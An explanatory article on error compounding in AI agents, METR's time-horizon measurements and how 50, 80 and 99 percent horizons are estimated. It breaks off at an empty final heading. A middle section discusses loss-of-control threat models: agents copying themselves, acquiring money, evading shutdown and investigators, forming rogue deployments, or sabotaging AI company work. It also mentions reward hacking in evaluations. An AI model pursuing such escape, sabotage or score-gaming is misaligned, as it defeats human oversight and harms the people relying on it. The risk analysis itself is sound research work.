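# Error compounding and the reliability needed for sustained unsupervised AI operation

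## Time horizons, success rates and unsupervised operation

Error compounding is the way small chances of error at each step of a long task accumulate into a large chance that the whole task fails. It matters for AI agents, systems that work by taking many actions in a row, because people increasingly leave them to work unsupervised. Without someone to correct it, an agent has to get every step right or repair its own mistakes. Much of the debate over how long agents can do this draws on the time horizon, a measurement introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

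### Agents, steps and runs

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI model together with software, called a scaffold, that lets it take actions, receive the results and act again. A step is one action and its result. An agent repairing a faulty program might open a file in one step, run the program's tests in the next, then change a line and run the tests again. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish, and can take a few steps or many hundreds.

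Unsupervised operation is a run, or a series of runs, in which no person corrects the agent's errors. A person still writes the instructions and may judge the result afterwards, but nobody steps in while the agent is working if it misreads the instructions or deletes the wrong file. Automatic tests or the agent itself may still catch such mistakes. A programmer who reads every change an agent proposes and sends back the bad ones is supervising it, even if the agent writes all the code.

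### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon puts the ability of an agent on a human scale. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the corresponding length for success four times in five. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR later enlarged the set to 228. The original tasks ran from a few seconds of human work to about 30 hours:

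| Time for a human expert | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

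METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and generally the same tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The original study by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, most often for the longest tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set.

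Next, the agent attempts the tasks. In the evaluations behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current estimates, the agent gets six independent runs at each task, within a limit on time and tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). A program scores the result. If a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold for success. Staff then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The agent works alone during each run, so each run is a short period of unsupervised operation.

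The last stage is to fit a curve. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success down to near-certain failure, to the agent's results against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p comes to one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which p reaches 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons roughly five times shorter than 50 percent ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, fits that pattern: METR's figures, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed them on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours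 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

A time horizon describes the whole agent, so changing the software can shift it even when the model stays the same. When METR reran the same tasks in a different software framework, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The choice of tasks matters more. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 214 minutes, 55 percent above the earlier estimate.

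### Why a horizon is not a running time

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the hours a human expert would need to complete it. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for 16 hours before it breaks down. METR rejects that reading outright, though the news site gentic.news described the measure as how long an agent can pursue complex tasks "before requiring human intervention". Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a piece of code in one go. An agent four times as fast as an expert would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

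An agent with a short time horizon can still run for a long time. One that can only manage ten-minute tasks might sort incoming mail for a month, if each message is a separate small job and a mistake on one does not affect the next. METR makes the same distinction when it defines a task. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one without speaking to the others. METR wants its tasks to be coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

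The rule matters a good deal for unsupervised operation. A wrong answer to one problem in a set doesn't affect the others, but a wrong repair early in a debugging job can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Time horizons concern work like debugging, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Much of what people might leave an agent to do alone for weeks is a mixture of the two kinds.

The human experts METR uses for comparison come to each task like a new hire or freelance contractor, without the knowledge that an employee builds up on a project. Kwa and colleagues tried a small number of jobs from METR's own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held generally, which such a small sample cannot establish, a 16-hour task would take somebody who knew the project well about one to three hours.

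According to METR, an agent that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length falls somewhere between having an even chance at every task and always solving half of them while never solving the others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a good part of its failure rate came from particular tasks that it could not do even with repeated attempts.

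### The current figures

In the original study, the leading models' 50 percent horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more.

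| Model | When METR first listed it | 50 percent horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (enlarged set) | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours (enlarged set) | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and by the spring of 2026 the best agents were solving most of the tasks it had. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

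Other doubts concern the curve and the human timings. METR (2026) checked its own modelling choices and found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how agents do on the easiest tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

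ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human task timings. METR leaves out attempts in which the human failed, and counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic timing error as large as the spread between experts would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, and a horizon of 16 hours is best read as "somewhere between a long day and a week".

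METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise in a year. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the older trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours by the middle of 2027. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less precise than the minutes and hours of the early measurements.

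The update also covered tasks that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon describes tasks with a checkable answer, and agents may manage much less on other tasks.

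Time horizons at 80 percent success are shorter and less settled. Alex Albert of Anthropic said that the early Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon more than twice that of the next best model, but gave no number of hours. If the earlier fivefold gap between 50 and 80 percent horizons still held, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds 80 percent horizons in real research work inside OpenAI and Google far below what METR's chart would suggest.

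METR counts a run as failed if its result misses the threshold for success. The agent may have handed in work with a single serious defect and still be able to start on the next task. Failing half of all week-long tasks therefore does not by itself show that an agent cannot keep working for months with nobody to correct it.

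## The argument that errors compound

The main reason to doubt that agents can work alone for long is that errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The probabilities multiply, so the agent completes the task with probability p^n. Because p is below 1, this probability shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete a 10-step task 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 runs.

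The same thing happens when a result has to meet many requirements at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2024 test called TravelPlanner, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to plan multi-day trips. GPT-4 met individual requirements fairly often but produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6 percent of the time. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 60 percent of the time would meet all ten about 0.6 percent of the time.

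### How long a task can be

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. Call the success rate s and the number of steps H. At that length p^H equals s. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, and so

H = ln s / ln p

If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right, its chance of success falls to 80 percent at about 22 steps (ln 0.8 / ln 0.99 = −0.223 / −0.01005) and to 50 percent at about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005).

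| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 80 percent success | Steps at 99 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99 percent | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99 percent | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50 percent length is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The same small increase in p also adds far more steps when p is already high. Raising p from 90 to 90.1 percent adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50 percent length, while raising it from 99 to 99.1 percent adds about eight steps and raising it from 99.8 to 99.9 percent adds nearly 350.

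Optimists can therefore use the formula too. An agent that improves from 99 percent per step to 99.5 and then to 99.75 doubles its 50 percent length each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277. On a test of single steps, the gains would be half a percentage point and then a quarter, so progress would seem to be slowing. Sinha and colleagues used this to explain how METR's time horizons could keep doubling while scores on short tests leveled off. The formula does not explain why error rates should keep halving, and the evidence for that is the measured growth in horizons.

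### Lusser's law

Engineers used this multiplication long before language models existed. They apply it to series systems, which work only if every part works. The reliability of such a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, so a machine with 1,000 parts, each 99.9 percent reliable, works only 37 percent of the time.

The product rule is also called Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 missiles of the Second World War all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser analyzed the missile and derived the rule, which explained how a missile made of good parts could still be unreliable.

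Lusser later worked on rockets in the United States. In The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, the reporter Reid Collins recalled a mid-1950s interview in which Lusser said that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. Lusser died in January 1969, a few months before the first landing. Officials of the Saturn program, which built the moon rockets, were also too pessimistic, expecting half of the ten Saturn I launches to fail, according to the program history *Stages to Saturn*. None did, and neither did any of the 22 later Saturn launches. If each of the first ten had really had an even chance of failing, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

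The product rule was sound, but the forecasts failed because the parts were more reliable than expected, or because the rockets could survive the loss of some of them. Anyone who applies the rule to AI agents likewise has to justify both the error rate and the assumption that any single error is fatal.

### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same reasoning to text. Autoregressive language models write one token at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun said that every new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If those errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption", the chance of staying inside the set falls exponentially with the length of the answer.

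Fridman asked whether the training data, which mostly contain true statements, would pull the text back toward the truth. LeCun thought not. Developers can train a model on the questions that most people ask, he argued, but the range of possible prompts is so vast that training covers only a tiny part of it. He expected the model to produce nonsense when given prompts outside that part.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and calculates that a model with an error rate of 1 percent per token has an even chance of producing a fully correct answer of about 70 tokens. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, that length rises to about 700 tokens, roughly a page of English.

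In September 2025, LeCun was still telling audiences that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By then models were writing long, working programs, and a year later the best of them could finish tasks that take a person a week. The argument has failed as a forecast of how much a language model can write before it goes wrong. If a model writes 100,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time, the chance that any one token ruins the result can be no more than about 1 in 144,000. Either wrong tokens are that rare, or most of them do no lasting harm.

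Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions. A model with a checker, such as a program that verifies each line of a mathematical proof, may be able to recover by going back and trying again when the checker rejects a line. An agent often gets similar feedback, such as an error message after it runs a command, and can change its next action. LeCun's argument, however, concerned a model that simply keeps writing.

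### From tokens to tasks

For agents, counting steps makes more sense than counting tokens, but there is no obvious way to divide a task into steps. Editing a file could count as one step or as ten. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), avoided this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a human, as METR does. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, if it has not failed yet, is always the same. Under this assumption, the chance of completing an hour of work is the same whether the hour is treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

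An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Each further half-life of work halves the success rate again. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting both days right.

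Ord found that this model fit METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, though without a formal statistical comparison. The fit suggested to Ord that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can cause the whole task to fail, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

### The argument applied to loss of control

The same reasoning somewhat eases the most serious fears about AI, including loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that tried to escape control would probably have to carry out a long project. It might have to copy itself to outside computers, earn or steal money to pay for them, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. If the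 agent cannot go long without a serious error, it cannot sustain such a project alone.

Even if every premise of the argument holds, the reassurance it offers can disappear quickly. Suppose that a harmful project would take a human expert a working year, about 2,000 hours, and that an agent has a half-life of 40 hours. The project then lasts 50 half-lives, and the agent's chance of completing it is about one in a quadrillion. If the half-life grew tenfold, as recent trends in time horizons would imply within a year, the project would last only five half-lives and the chance would be about 3 percent.

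METR relied on reasoning of this kind in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One danger it considered was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people while evading shutdown. METR extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead and estimated a worst-case 50 percent horizon of about 13.5 hours. It thought most similar projections would stay below 20 hours, and expected the 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

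In 2025, METR judged rogue replication by such agents very unlikely. It expected evading police and fraud investigators to take "significant robustness and reliability" in operations much more complex than its test tasks. It also noted that agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR limited its conclusion to the next six months and warned that a technical breakthrough could overturn it. The best agents can now do tasks well over 20 hours long, so the 2025 judgment no longer covers them.

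METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026 could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but lacked the means to make it highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says the agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability needed to withstand a serious investigation. On this view, unreliability limits how long a rogue deployment would last but does not prevent one from starting. METR expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

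The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, connects loss of control with long projects more loosely. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's scenarios depend on AI systems gaining abilities that include evading oversight and executing long-term plans. The Singapore Consensus cites the report for its own judgment that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". This is a broader claim than the compounding argument, because reliability over a long plan is only one of the abilities in question.

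A low rating can also reflect poor evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributed this finding to immature evaluations and warned against reading it as a sign of low risk.

### The five premises

The argument about loss of control depends on five premises: every step is needed, steps fail independently, the chance of error stays constant, errors are not repaired, and the feared outcome requires the whole chain. If any premise is false, the true risk may be higher or lower than the formula implies.

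A failed step makes the whole task fail only if there is no way around it. Suppose a task has 20 stages and an agent knows one method for each, which works 90 percent of the time. The agent completes the task 12 percent of the time. If it knows a second, equally reliable and independent method for each stage, and can tell when the first has failed, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. Errors in some steps also matter very little. For example, a badly worded comment does not stop a program from running.

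Steps do not fail independently if errors tend to occur in the same runs. Imagine an agent that gets every step right in 99 runs out of 100, but misunderstands its instructions in the remaining run and gets every step wrong. Averaged over all runs, it gets 99 percent of steps right. The formula predicts that it will complete 37 percent of 100-step tasks, but it completes 99 percent. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will do on a long task.

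The chance of error could fall during a task if the hardest part is working out what to do at the start. It could rise if the work becomes more complicated or the agent loses track of what it has done. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step over the first 50 steps would complete a 100-step task 58 percent of the time if its accuracy then rose to 99.9 percent, but only 22 percent of the time if it fell to 98 percent. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their tasks went on, so the formula would overestimate success on long tasks if it used the accuracy of the early steps.

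An error need not make a task fail if the agent notices it and undoes its effects in time. An agent that makes an error in 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent. The task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Recovery is harder when an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An agent hiding from investigators might also have few chances to recover, since one mistake could expose it.

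The last premise is false if an agent can cause the harm without finishing a long project. One success among many attempts may be enough, or an unfinished attempt may do the damage. In its 2025 evaluation, for example, METR acknowledged that agents working inside an AI company might sabotage its work, and so make a later takeover harder to prevent, even if they could not survive on their own.

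## What a 50 or 80 percent horizon implies at other success rates

An agent working on tasks at its 50 percent horizon fails half the time, which is too often for most work that nobody will check. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time horizon study, wrote for METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because errors in them are costly or hard to detect.

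Converting a published horizon to another success rate, such as 80, 98 or 99 percent, requires a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length. A 50 percent horizon fixes only one point on that curve, and the rest depends on the shape the analyst assumes. Three shapes are in use: the constant hazard that Toby Ord proposed in 2025, METR's log-logistic curve, and the Weibull curve that Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's data in January 2026. They give similar answers around 50 percent success but very different ones for very short and very long tasks.

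An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would roughly match the best agents of late 2026.

### Three curves

With a constant hazard, the agent's chance of success halves with every additional 40 hours of work. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. Turning the formula around gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

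t = h × log₂(1/p)

If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon is log₂(1/0.8) × 40, or 0.322 × 40, which is 12.9 hours. At 99 percent the factor is 0.0145 and the horizon is 35 minutes. Ord's Forethought essay gives the same conversion for any pair of success rates, with the horizon at p being ln p / ln q times the horizon at q. As a rule of thumb, the 80 percent horizon is a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon a seventieth. Each further nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) divides the horizon by ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, the rule gives 19 minutes at 80 percent. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

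METR's log-logistic curve, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), can be turned around in the same way:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/4 at 80 percent and 1/99 at 99 percent. The answer now depends on the slope β as well as h. A slope of 0.86 makes the 80 percent horizon a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, the gap Kwa and colleagues originally found. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found about the same slope for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At that slope, the 40-hour agent has an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 11.5 minutes.

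The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, the shape k, to the constant-hazard formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

t = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles. The 80 percent horizon is then 0.322^(1/0.6) × 40 hours, or 6 hours, and the 99 percent horizon is about 2 minutes.

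| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.86 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 93 hours | 201 hours | 163 hours |
| 50 percent | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 percent | 12.9 hours | 8.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90 percent | 6.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99 percent | 35 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 3.5 minutes | 47 seconds | 3 seconds |

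At an 80 percent success rate, the longest horizon is about twice the shortest. At 99 percent it is 17 times as long, and at 99.9 percent nearly 80 times.

On tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, constant hazard becomes the most pessimistic of the three. For a 160-hour task, four times the horizon, it predicts a 6 percent success rate, compared with 23 percent for the log-logistic curve and 20 percent for the Weibull curve. On a one-hour task it is the most optimistic, predicting 98 percent, compared with 96 percent for the log-logistic curve and 93 percent for the Weibull curve. An agent would fail about one such task in 58 under constant hazard and one in 14 under the Weibull curve.

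### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. According to Zhao, it was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and near 0.37 for METR's human experts. These findings led Ord to abandon the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because the parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since adding an adjustable parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, so the result doesn't establish that the hazard falls during a task.

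The human figure is consistent with what Ord noticed in 2025. METR's human experts succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.37 predicts 22 percent. However, the human results combine people of different skill, which alone could flatten the curve.

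For the same 50 percent horizon, a lower shape means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. If a person and an agent both had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, with shapes of 0.37 and 0.6, the person would complete 31 percent of 160-hour tasks and the agent 20 percent. But the person's 80 percent horizon would be under two hours, while the agent's would be six hours. The person's curve would also give a 99 percent horizon of about one and a half seconds, which is short enough to be a good reason to distrust the curve so far from the data.

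The data do not clearly favor either the Weibull or the log-logistic curve. Ord reported that the log-logistic fit slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but leaned toward the Weibull as the more plausible curve before considering the data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found little difference between simple curves when it compared exponential decay (constant hazard) with METR's method on a different set of problems, made up of mathematical programming puzzles. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

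The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree closely in the middle of the range but not at high success rates. Ord noted that the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve's, and concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". The size of the gap depends on the fitted slopes, and in the 40-hour example it is only 5.5-fold. With the Weibull shape at 0.6, the gap reaches twentyfold when the log-logistic slope is about 1.13, close to the 1.11 that Zhao found for GPT-5 on METR's original tasks. If both curves instead pass through 40 hours at 50 percent and 6 hours at 80 percent, the 99 percent horizon is 4.6 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 2.1 minutes on the Weibull.

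### How well METR can measure an 80 percent horizon

METR's fitted curve has only two parameters, h and β, so it cannot fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. Kwa therefore warned that the 80 percent horizon is not a fully independent estimate, and called it "kind of an afterthought". An agent that improves only on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80 percent horizon can fall.

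Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and this method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure that had a one in 1,000 chance under the curve is ten times the penalty for a failure that had an even chance. A few failures on tasks that take a person seconds can therefore change the estimate for tasks that take hours.

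In March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician writing for METR, showed how large the effect can be by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the record, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Zhao estimated an unusually shallow slope of about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes its 80 percent horizon a tenth of its 50 percent horizon instead of a fifth. With this slope, the 40-hour agent would have a horizon of about 4 hours at 80 percent and little more than a minute at 99 percent. The shallow slope also makes the improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 look smaller at 80 percent than at 50 percent. In Zhao's fits, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled between the two models, from 294 to 664 minutes, while the 80 percent horizon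 rose only 30 percent, from about 52 to 68 minutes.

Some of the difference in slope is probably noise. Barry tested each kind of curve by leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. If all models share a slope, the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is the same for every model, so an unusually wide gap for one model is weak evidence about that model.

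Until March 2026, METR's software contained a term that favored shallow slopes, which METR removed as a mistake. The term generally lowered 80 percent horizons and raised the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. Imprecise human timings may also make 80 percent horizons too low. Barry estimated that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert guesses within a factor of four. If some "one-hour" tasks really take three hours, agents will fail more of them and seem less reliable on short work. Correcting for this might raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase. In a later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertain human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent.

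### Re-estimates that model each task's difficulty

Tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an agent, which lowers its average success rate when its rate on a typical task is high. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or odds of 4 to 1. If half the tasks of that length are easier and its odds on them are 20 times higher, it succeeds at 99 percent of them. If its odds on the other half are 20 times lower, it succeeds at 17 percent of those. Its average across all the tasks is 58 percent, well below the 80 percent for a typical task.

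Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this spread with item-response theory, which educational testers use to infer student ability and question difficulty together. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss found an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstated 80 percent horizons roughly tenfold because its figures described typical tasks.

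Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks at each length, so the spread in difficulty already affects the slope. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method measured success on typical tasks, but did not withdraw the low estimates. Barry had built a similar model and also used randomly chosen tasks, but got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Barry suspected that the difference from Moss's results came from tasks whose human completion times were guesses. Moss had counted errors in those guesses as real variation in difficulty, while Barry treated such tasks separately. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's estimate was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. Doubling METR's figure, in line with Barry's results, would give about 84 minutes.

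Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested their re-estimates more strictly by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions near both the 50 and the 80 percent level. Their estimates did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures, but most of the gain came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves and the old one nearly coincided.

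### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Kwa estimated that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent is more than 99 percent reliable therefore takes at least about 300 tasks, with no failures. To show this separately for each doubling of task length from one minute to about 32 hours, METR would need about 3,300 tasks, but its enlarged set had 228.

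Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute, because repeated runs mostly give the same result as the first. Fithian and Nguyen found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent and task length alone had determined the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60 percent. The tasks also have to resemble real work, or the test may miss the kinds of task the agent would fail at in use.

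Broken tasks also make horizons at high success rates hard to measure. If 2 percent of the tasks in a test have faulty instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent cannot score above 98 percent. Every model's measured 99 percent horizon would then be zero.

Agents' success rates may also have a real ceiling, if agents occasionally fail even at trivial tasks. One of the curves METR tried allows for this by capping success at 99.5 percent. Barry took the idea from research on people, who fail at trivial tasks roughly once in 100 to 200 attempts. With that ceiling and a slope of 0.86, the 40-hour agent's 99 percent horizon would fall from 11.5 minutes to about 5, and the agent would have no 99.9 percent horizon.

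### What the published figures support

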